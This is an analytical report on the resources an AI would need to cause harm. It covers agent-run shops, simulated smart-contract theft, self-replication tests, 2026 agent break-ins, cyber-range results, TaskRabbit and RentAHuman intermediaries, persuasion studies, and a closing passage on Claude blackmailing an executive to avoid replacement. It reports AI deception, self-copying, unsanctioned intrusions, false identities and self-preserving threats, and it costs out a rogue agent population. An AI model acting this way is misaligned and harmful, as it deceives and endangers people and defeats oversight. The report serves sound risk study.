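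### Misusing existing systems and building new ones

An attacker who misuses an existing system needs far less than one who builds a new system, because others have already paid for the equipment and made it work. The 19 hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 used aircraft that others had designed and built. The commission that investigated the attacks put the cost of the plot at $400,000 to $500,000. The scarce resources were access to cockpits, some flying lessons and men willing to die. Airlines have since locked the cockpit doors, a cheap measure that blocks this route, although the aircraft themselves are as dangerous as before.

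Software makes access even cheaper. NotPetya, a malicious program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, spread through companies' own networks and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. AI can now do part of the hacking, as it did for an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*.

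Nobody has already made a new disease work, so someone has to find out whether it does, and the sceptics' arguments about experiments and practical skill apply in full. People at RAND have emphasised different barriers. Jeff Alstott said in the 2024 discussion that information and knowledge have historically been the barriers to biological weapons, whereas a 2025 RAND report cited by The Straits Times says that turning AI's knowledge into a weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory work. AI lowers the barrier a great deal if it is mostly knowledge that can be written down, but may lower it much less if it is mostly laboratory skill. Only trials with real people in laboratories can settle this.

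Deliberate warming falls between the two. The chemistry is known and the factories would be ordinary, but nobody has built them at anywhere close to the necessary scale.

Attacks that use existing systems face different limits from attacks that require new ones. Existing systems are protected by passwords, guards and officials who refuse an order, and all of these can fail within hours. Building new systems takes materials, experiments and time, which a stolen password does not provide.

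### A ladder of severity

Each row of the table gives the least demanding known way to cause that much harm, not counting what the attacker would need to come up with the plan.

| Outcome | What it would take | What already exists, and who has it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars of damage | Access to widely used software or networks | Companies and governments run the networks. Criminals already use AI to break into some | American estimate for NotPetya; The Straits Times |
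| Thousands of deaths | Control of a few dangerous machines, or people willing to seize them | Companies and states own the machines | The 11 September commission |
| Millions of deaths | An order to use nuclear weapons, or a deadly disease with the skill and laboratory to make it | Nine governments have the warheads. Many organisations have laboratories, but far fewer people have the skill | Scientific American; Los Angeles Times; The Straits Times |
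| Permanent loss of human control | Enough money, infrastructure and force to defeat every attempt at recovery, for as long as it takes | Rival states and companies hold all of these between them. No AI does | Axios; Common Dreams; Institute for Security and Technology |
| Extinction | A way to reach isolated communities, and a system that keeps working after its maintainers die | Too few warheads exist. Industry could make the gases, but nobody has the stock. No AI can maintain itself | Scientific American; The Sociable |

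The requirements grow with each row of the table, but by uneven amounts. Causing thousands of deaths takes roughly the same kind of access as causing billions of dollars in losses, used against machines instead of records. This is harder than it sounds, because operators can often switch equipment off or run it by hand.

How hard it is to go from killing thousands of people to killing millions depends on who is trying. A president with a nuclear arsenal can already do it without AI. Fear of retaliation has been the main restraint on such people so far, and *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) makes the same point about states long suspected of keeping biological weapons. A lone attacker has none of a president's resources, so this is the hardest step for that person and the one where better advice from AI could matter most. An AI acting by itself would have to deceive a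 president or find people to do its laboratory work. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so.

Permanent loss of control is worse than millions of deaths, but it isn't necessarily harder to bring about. It could happen without anyone being killed, using only armies, banks and power stations that exist today, if their owners had put AI in charge of them. This would be difficult because they belong to so many rivals, and an AI would have to keep control of all of them permanently.

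No existing system could be misused to cause human extinction. There are too few nuclear warheads, and a disease or a stock of gas would have to be made. Killing 99.99 per cent of people would still leave 820,000 alive, so an attacker would need to be able to find them, and to keep searching after almost everyone who runs the world's machinery had died. A human attacker who used AI would face the same problem, so either the attacker or the AI would have to survive the first attack, even if the attacker did not care which of them did.

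## Money, computing power and damage done through networks

Causing billions of dollars of damage, the lowest level of severity, takes little more than access to other people's software. Money, computing power and network access can all be transferred as data, so an AI system can obtain them without moving anything physical. This is where greater intelligence is most likely to bring more resources. The best evidence comes from AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps and operate other software.

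### Running a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers for a time to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

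Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claude look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Staff still had to rescue it from bad deals, and its customers, who worked for Anthropic, had begun to tire of haggling. Claude could not make purchases by itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each one.

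Andon Labs then tried shops that serve the public. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, a debit card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, the shop had made about $20,000 in sales after five months and had slightly more than $60,000 of the budget left. Fees to Anthropic for running the agent had also come to about $20,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, which does not match these figures.

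Luna probably lost more than the smaller figure. If the budget fell by about $40,000 and the shop took in $20,000, it spent about $60,000. Rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500 over five months, and the AI fees bring that to $57,500. That leaves only about $2,500 for all the stock and three employees' wages, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs separately.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm did no better. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that after about a month its agent, Mona, had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was on opening the café, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. A later Israeli report, ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, gives totals of about $38,000 spent and $9,000 earned before Andon Labs switched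 Mona from a Google model to one from OpenAI, which ordered less. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI fees matched or exceeded its sales.

There have been few such trials, and small shops run by people often fail too. The losses also partly reflect how AI companies train their models. Anthropic suspects that many of Claude's bad deals came from its training to be helpful, and etailment reports that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon Labs' tests. An agent that worked for a criminal, or pursued money for itself, might therefore do better, but it would still need customers, suppliers and someone to unlock the shop.

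### Stealing instead of selling

An AI that steals money doesn't need customers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of AI agents attacking *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to their own code. If the code has a flaw, anyone who finds it may be able to take the money without a bank's approval. The researchers ran all the attacks on simulated copies of the blockchain, so nobody lost any money.

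Researchers collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models between them worked out how to rob 207 of these, taking about $550 million in simulation. But some of the thefts had probably appeared in the models' training data. When the researchers counted only contracts robbed after the newest models' training data ended, the simulated takings fell to at most $4.6 million.

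A more realistic test used 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, and the simulated thefts were worth $3,694. Running the cheaper model cost $3,476. The profit was therefore $218, or $109 for each flaw, which at Luna's rate would keep one agent running for less than two days.

The study shows that an agent could make money from its skills without a human partner, though only on a very small scale. The profit margin would widen as models became cheaper and better, but shrink as contract owners used the same models to check their code before launch. A thief who wants a large sum has to find one that is badly guarded, as hackers working for North Korea did in February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Stolen cryptocurrency is also harder to spend, because every transfer on a public blockchain leaves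 a permanent record and most of the things an attacker might want to buy still have to be paid for in dollars.

### What a population of agents would cost

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, examined whether escaped AIs could live off their own income. It considered email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. METR calculated that AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of this market. They could use the money to rent or buy chips, and METR found no decisive barrier to a population of AIs doing the work of thousands of people or more. The analysis predates every trial described here and assumes that AIs can already compete with human fraudsters.

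Suppose each agent in such a population earns *m* dollars a month before paying for its own computing, which costs *c*. If it spends all its earnings on running itself and its copies, it pays for *m*/*c* agents the following month. When *m*/*c* is 2, the population doubles every month. At 1.1 it takes about seven months to double, and below 1 the population shrinks until it dies out. Luna's ratio was below 1, since its sales only equalled its AI fees and the shop also had to pay for rent and stock.

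The ratio would not stay constant either. Each new fraudster competes for the same victims, so *m* falls as the population grows, and growth stops when *m* equals *c*. The total income available therefore limits the number of agents.

Luna's fees give a price for *c*. They came to $20,000 over five months, or $48,000 a year for an agent running around the clock. If renting one Nvidia H100, the AI chip used earlier to estimate electricity, costs $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 a year, those fees would pay for 2.2 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025.

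| Money spent in a year | Agents at Luna's price | Chips the money would rent | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 21 | 46 | 0.0003% |
| $100 million | 2,100 | 4,600 | 0.03% |
| $1 billion | 21,000 | 46,000 | 0.3% |
| $48 billion | 1 million | 2.2 million | 15% |

The shares are on the high side, because Anthropic's fees presumably include a profit and the world has added many chips since 2025, but the numbers still allow a rough judgement. The $4.6 million from the simulated thefts would pay for 96 agents for a year, and an income of $300 million, in the range METR had in mind, would support about 6,250. A few thousand agents would use a very small share of the world's computing power. The million copies at the lower end of Karnofsky's population argument would need about a seventh of it, and nobody could buy that much without the whole industry noticing.

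Criminals resell stolen access to AI models at prices from $0.10 to $25 per million *tokens*, the short pieces of text by which companies bill, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, which draws on a report by Google. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second without stopping would produce about 1.6 billion in a year, which would cost about $39,000 at the top price and about $160 at the bottom one. At those prices, $1 million would run anywhere from 25 agents to more than 6,000 for a year. The cheapest access presumably buys weaker models, and the text an agent reads also costs money. But anyone who counts on the cost of computing as a safeguard has to allow for black-market prices that differ by a factor of 250.

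### Copying itself to another computer

To operate outside its developer's control, an AI would also have to copy its *weights*, the very large file of numbers that makes up a model, to a computer that could run them. It would need to get hold of the file, obtain money, rent a server, pass the server owner's checks, install itself and keep running after somebody noticed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can replicate themselves. In April 2025 it reported that the best models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. In its December 2025 review, it reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025 for the two best models. AISI ran all these tests in controlled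 settings, with simplified versions of the real obstacles.

An AI that succeeds in 60 per cent of separate exercises may have a much lower chance of escaping, because an escape can take several steps. If it took five, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would work about 8 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 55 per cent. The protection from needing several steps therefore depends on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone, which controlled exercises don't measure.

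Ordinary malicious programs already copy themselves very effectively. One that spread among software developers in May 2026 infected more than 170 software packages with over 518 million total downloads, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Such programs are small and run on almost any computer, but a leading AI model needs several expensive chips for each copy, so it can't spread through office computers in the same way.

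An AI running on a few rented servers could send commands to any number of hijacked computers, known together as a *botnet*. Computing power therefore limits the number of agents much more than the number of hijacked computers they control.

### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the largest known example of agents working together against a real company. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would be scored.

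SC Media reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they gained full control of one. They reached private data and passwords, and some of them copied confidential test material into a public dataset. The campaign also caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems. Moyo (2026) reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. OpenAI said customers' data and services were unaffected. The main known costs were the repairs, the replacement of passwords and a lawsuit against OpenAI by California's attorney general.

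At Luna's price, running 1,200 agents would cost about $58 million a year, or about half a million dollars for the three days of the attack. These agents may have worked much harder than a shopkeeper does, and so cost more, but a criminal gang could afford a sum of that size. Skill was scarcer than money or chips in this case, and the agents' skill came from the model.

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. In one case an agent published a malicious package in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour before the library's operators removed it. Fifteen real computers ran the package, and one of them gave the agent a way into a security company's systems.

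On 15 October, India's cyber security agency warned that agents being tested by AI companies had read confidential records at several Indian organisations. A senior official told The Indian Express that the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the damage was relatively limited because they had found the intrusions and reported them in time (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). Later that month, AI agents reportedly reached Anthropic's own business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

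People have also used agents to break in deliberately. In September the security company GreyNoise reported that attackers had used AI to attack a program that manages office printers. They got into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. At an American high school they controlled the whole network seven minutes after getting in, but they did not get that far with most victims. Google has described Russian-speaking hackers whose agents looked for weaknesses in French media, entertainment and education websites and attacked them without human help. RMF24's *Google alarmuje*, a Polish news report, calls this probably the first fully automated cyberattack.

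None of these incidents seems to have killed anyone, and most of the damage was to information. But the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into companies without having any money of their own, any equipment or any authority over those companies.

### Practice attacks on companies and industrial plants

The incidents show that agents can get into real systems, but not how far they could go against a prepared target. AISI studies this on simulated networks. One exercise imitates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best model of August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, while the best model of February 2026 completed almost ten with the same budget.

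In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's first exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. The second exercise matters more for physical harm because its seven steps end with interference in the equipment of a simulated power station. Models from early 2026 completed only one or two of these steps on average. Mythos Preview did not finish the exercise at first, but by May a newer version had, also in 3 of 10 attempts.

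So within two months, models had partly overcome a barrier that looked solid in March. The simulated networks were easier than many real ones, however, because nobody was defending them and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real plants also have mechanical safety devices and staff who notice when a gauge looks wrong. Finishing the exercise shows that a model can reach the controls of a poorly defended plant, but how much damage it could do there depends on the plant.

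### How far the damage reaches

Human attackers have been trying to do harm through networks for decades, and several attacks have been very expensive.

| Attack | Damage |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's electricity grid, 2015 | About 230,000 people without power for up to six hours |
| WannaCry, 2017 | £92 million for England's health service alone, with about 19,000 cancelled appointments |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide |
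| Synnovis, a London blood-testing company, 2024 | About £33 million, and one death to which a hospital said the delays had contributed |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About £1.9 billion, with car production stopped for about five weeks |

Cyberattacks have generally caused large financial losses but very few deaths. A 2019 study of the WannaCry attack found no rise in deaths at the affected hospitals, although they admitted fewer patients. Doctors and engineers can usually fall back on paper, telephones and manual switches for a while, as Ukraine's grid operators did.

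Amodei expects much worse. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, IBTimes UK reports. That would be at least twenty times the cost of NotPetya. His prediction is about financial damage, and nobody has tested it. But losses on this scale could kill people indirectly if hospitals, food deliveries and payments failed together.

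Recovery time matters more than the number of computers an attacker reaches. Hurricane Maria, which left much of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, led to about 3,000 deaths among 3.3 million people, many of them long after the storm. At the same rate, about 300,000 people would die across the United States. This comparison overstates what a blackout alone would do, since the hurricane also wrecked roads, homes and hospitals. But it suggests that an attack through networks could cause mass death if it kept essential services down for months across a whole country.

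No known attack has come close to that. An attacker would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, do it in many places at once, and keep engineers from running what was left by hand. An AI with access to many plants might be better than any human team at attacking them all at once. But whether it could damage the equipment depends on how the equipment is built, and whether it could prevent manual operation depends on how many trained engineers remain. The loss of skilled staff that Smith worries about could therefore matter more than the attacker's intelligence.

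Large failures also happen without an attacker. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American air traffic regulator, and the homeland security secretary said a technology contact had suggested that superintelligence might be to blame. Investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. If an AI did cause outages, people might not suspect it for some time, because they would first look for an ordinary fault.

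### Identity checks, spending limits and shutdown

To get money, an AI has to get past the institutions that hold it. In Sweden, almost every business contract or application to the authorities requires BankID, a digital identity tied to a citizen's personal number. The AI agent Mona could not get one, and ynet reports that Swedish newspapers described how it worked around this. It still arranged electricity, opened accounts with suppliers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But Mona had a legitimate company behind it. An escaped AI would have to borrow, buy or steal an identity, and replace it each time somebody discovered the fraud.

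Banks must by law know who their customers are, but cloud companies, which rent out computers, often ask for little more than a working payment card. In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. This would make it harder for an AI to rent a server in its own name, but not through a willing accomplice. These checks hinder criminals who use AI much less, because they can use their own identities or buy stolen ones from each other.

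Spending limits cap the loss even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic kept Claude from completing purchases without a person, and Luna can't lose more than Andon Labs puts in its account. An AI company can also cap what each customer can spend, which limits how many agents a thief can run on one stolen account. But the cap applies to each account separately, so someone with a thousand stolen accounts has a thousand times the limit.

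Whoever runs the model has the most power to limit the damage. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy at once, as soon as it knows there is a reason to. In July, OpenAI took several days to notice a problem. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July. In the Indian cases, none of the organisations detected the intrusions on their own.

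Public disclosure is slower still. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against AI agents, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the typical delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the reports fully explained the cause. During a delay that long, another agent could get through the same weakness at another company.

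Shutdown also depends on who controls the computers. Several companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and a person who runs one on their own machine can ignore the developer. These models are usually somewhat weaker than the best private ones. If one of them could do what the Hugging Face agents did, neither its developer nor a bank could switch it off. The owners of the networks it attacked would have to keep it out, or the police would have to find the machine.

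## People as an AI system's hands

An AI system may find a person to do what it cannot do through a network, such as sign a lease, collect a parcel, pass an identity check or set fire to a building. A *human intermediary* is someone who carries out a physical or legal step for an AI system, knowingly or not. In Yudkowsky's story about the tiny factory, the AI system needs only one human intermediary.

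An AI could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving, persuading or threatening them. Criminals often combine these methods, for example by paying a courier and lying about what is in the parcel. But each method can fail. A paid worker can take the money and do nothing, a deceived one may start asking questions, a persuaded one may have second thoughts, and a threatened one has a good reason to call the police.

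### The worker who solved a puzzle for GPT-4

The best-known case comes from a test that ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, to find out whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that GPT-4 had a lot of help in getting a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The popular version, in which GPT-4 hired the worker and pretended to have poor eyesight, leaves out this help.

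The testers gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250. They told it to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. GPT-4 couldn't operate a browser, so a researcher did the typing and clicking and described the screen to it.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and answered his messages. He opened the account within minutes, but the login page showed another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 then planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced this idea with the statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

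GPT-4 went back to the worker, who asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. Nobody had suggested the lie. The worker sent the answer, but by then the puzzle had expired, probably because passing messages back and forth took so long, and the researchers stopped.

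The test therefore shows that a 2023 model could invent a plausible excuse to keep a worker's cooperation, but not that it could have found, paid and used a worker by itself. The critic thinkingaides complains in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that very few people who heard the story had read the six pages of documentation. Today's agents can operate a browser without a researcher's help, but somebody still has to supply the account and the money, or the agent has to steal them.

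### Sites where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can post a job, choose a worker and release the payment without anyone clicking a button. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers.

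Of these jobs, 99 came through a software connection and not through the website. This doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because a person can use the same connection, but there were other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The true number of automated posts could also be higher, because an agent using an ordinary browser would have looked like a person.

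The median pay was $25, and the jobs attracted tens of thousands of applications, but employers made very few hires. The 303 jobs offered 12,049 places, and the study's counts put the share filled at either 0.8 or 2.4 per cent. One researcher followed an Instagram page, as a job required, and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

Some people applied for work that looked dishonest. One employer offered $12 to $15 for each new Gmail account, with up to 100 places, and got 87 applications. Another wanted help with one-time login codes, which protect accounts from thieves, and got 79. A third offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews. Applying is easier than doing the job, so these numbers are an upper limit on how many people would have done the work. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people misusing the site, but only hints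 of agents doing things their owners had not approved.

A worker on RentAHuman had no reliable way to know who the employer was. The site labelled the employer as human on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software. GPT-4 had to lie when the worker asked, but an agent on RentAHuman could often rely on the label to mislead the worker. The site could easily have stopped the crudest abuse. Seven simple rules, such as a search for phrases about creating accounts, would have flagged 52 jobs with one false alarm, though careful wording would get around them.

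*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the same market at the end of May and found 980 listings on RentAHuman and one across two rival sites. Of the 779 listings that offered real tasks, 378 required someone to act in the physical world. Employers had already cancelled more than half of the 779. The site's labels linked only 72 to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 names.

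An AI that hires a stranger can't see whether he did the job, so it has to ask for proof. Of the 779 tasks, 37 per cent required photographs and 31 per cent required proof of identity. These requirements are a nuisance to workers on lawful jobs, but they are a serious weakness in a criminal plan because dated photographs and verified names would help a detective investigate it.

At least one strange physical job did get done. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, a content creator released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for an AI agent called Klawfman, for a fee of $270. He said he had worked for two days without being paid, while the people who ran the agent said they had sent the money. Those people were involved throughout, so the AI did not act alone. RentAHuman's founders describe newer uses on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, including a laundromat managed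 by AI, but they are advertising their own business.

### Working for an AI

Andon Labs' shop and café offer better evidence, because their staff worked for an AI manager for months. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers, all on its own. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, hired two people in much the same way. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it did not tell them at the outset that an AI would be their only boss. But when one applicant asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews, Luna told him he would not.

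These people could accept the jobs safely because a real company backed the AI. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. A cautious applicant would notice that an escaped AI could offer none of this.

Luna managed its staff badly. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. By the fourth month it had excused 27 late arrivals and approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. One employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss", Entrepreneur reports.

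The first employee Luna dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy, and people at the company then carried out the dismissal, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

The staff supplied judgement as well as physical labour. In Stockholm, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). One worker told Swedish reporters that Mona would have had great difficulty without him there to fix things, ynet reports. A page on the San Francisco shop's website, written in Luna's voice,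 gives a more favourable account, in which Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck (Andon Market).

The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what a café is for. People who don't know the purpose of a job can't correct a mistake in their instructions, so an AI that hides its plan from its helpers loses much of what made these trials work.

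Hiding the plan from the people who carry it out might leave nobody guilty of the crime, however. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an AI agent that divides a crime into small jobs and hires a different person for each. One might rent a van and another photograph a building, without knowing about each other. Under the law's *innocent agent* principle, someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person is guilty, while the unwitting person usually is not. But an AI can't be guilty of anything, and the person who set it a lawful goal may not have intended a crime. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of intent, for risks that are common knowledge.

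This would give workers a reason to ask questions, but it would not deter the AI. Splitting up the work is also useful only for steps that look harmless on their own. A request to photograph a building raises little suspicion, but a request to grow bacteria or cut a power line is hard to disguise.

### False identities

AI agents have already tried to deceive people while working on another task. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

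In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them, created several false identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent files to other people, one of whom grew suspicious and opened the code in a sealed environment where it could do no damage.

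Human attackers have succeeded with the same trick by being more patient. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux computers depend on, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that its only maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan control. Jia Tan then added hidden malicious code, which reached test versions of Linux before an engineer noticed that logging in took half a second too long. The AISI agent was active for only three days, and an agent that made useful contributions for two years would be much harder to refuse.

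AISI's set-up made the behaviour more likely. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI found no harm from the incident, but says that several cases came close. Almost everything publicly known about the incident comes from AISI. It declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans an independent review with METR.

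### Can AI out-persuade people?

An AI system can use deception to get help from people who don't know what they are helping with, but getting someone to help knowingly takes persuasion. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at persuading people to act against their own interests.

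Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the largest relevant comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of their four experiments, a participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to international debating champions, and the best could win £1,000.

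| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 of practice | 9.7 |
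| AI | | About 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. The debaters' coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by about four points.

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. This is worrying because an AI recruiting helpers would have no reason to be accurate.

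In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Few people would say that a small gift to a well-known children's charity goes against the giver's interests, except in the narrowest sense that the giver ends up with less. The most anyone could lose was £1 they had just received, and they may have been glad to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase suggests something more like sending savings to a fraudster or hiding stolen goods. Nobody in the experiment had to take a risk, break a law or keep a secret, so the result does not refute their prediction.

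These experiments weaken the contrast Narayanan and Kapoor draw with chess, where they accept that AI has a decisive advantage in speed, because speed was also AI's advantage here. But each human persuader typed alone and could not paste in prepared text. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind a team with a library of ready-made answers, and nobody has tested AI against such a team.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the donors got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeals had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading matters little if an intermediary has only one errand to do tonight, but keeping one loyal for a year would need repeated contact, which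 an AI can provide cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

An AI recruiting helpers, like one setting up Karnofsky's hidden headquarters, depends more on the people who are easiest to persuade than on the average person. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to an illegal errand. An AI that writes to a million people would find 100 helpers. If one in 1,000 of the others reported the message, the police would get about 1,000 reports. Police already receive more reports of suspicious messages than they can follow up, so the AI might escape notice, but only if its messages look like ordinary fraud.

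Some people need little persuading to attempt violence. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and it answered "That's very wise." Police arrested him later that month with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook puts the arrest at Buckingham Palace). Krook writes that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The chatbot didn't choose the target and wasn't using him to pursue a goal. A system that was pursuing one could look for people like Chail, but they would be unreliable helpers and quite likely to get caught.

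### Threats

Evidence on threats comes mainly from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic put leading models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace the AI and company emails revealed that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and no real person had to decide whether to give in.

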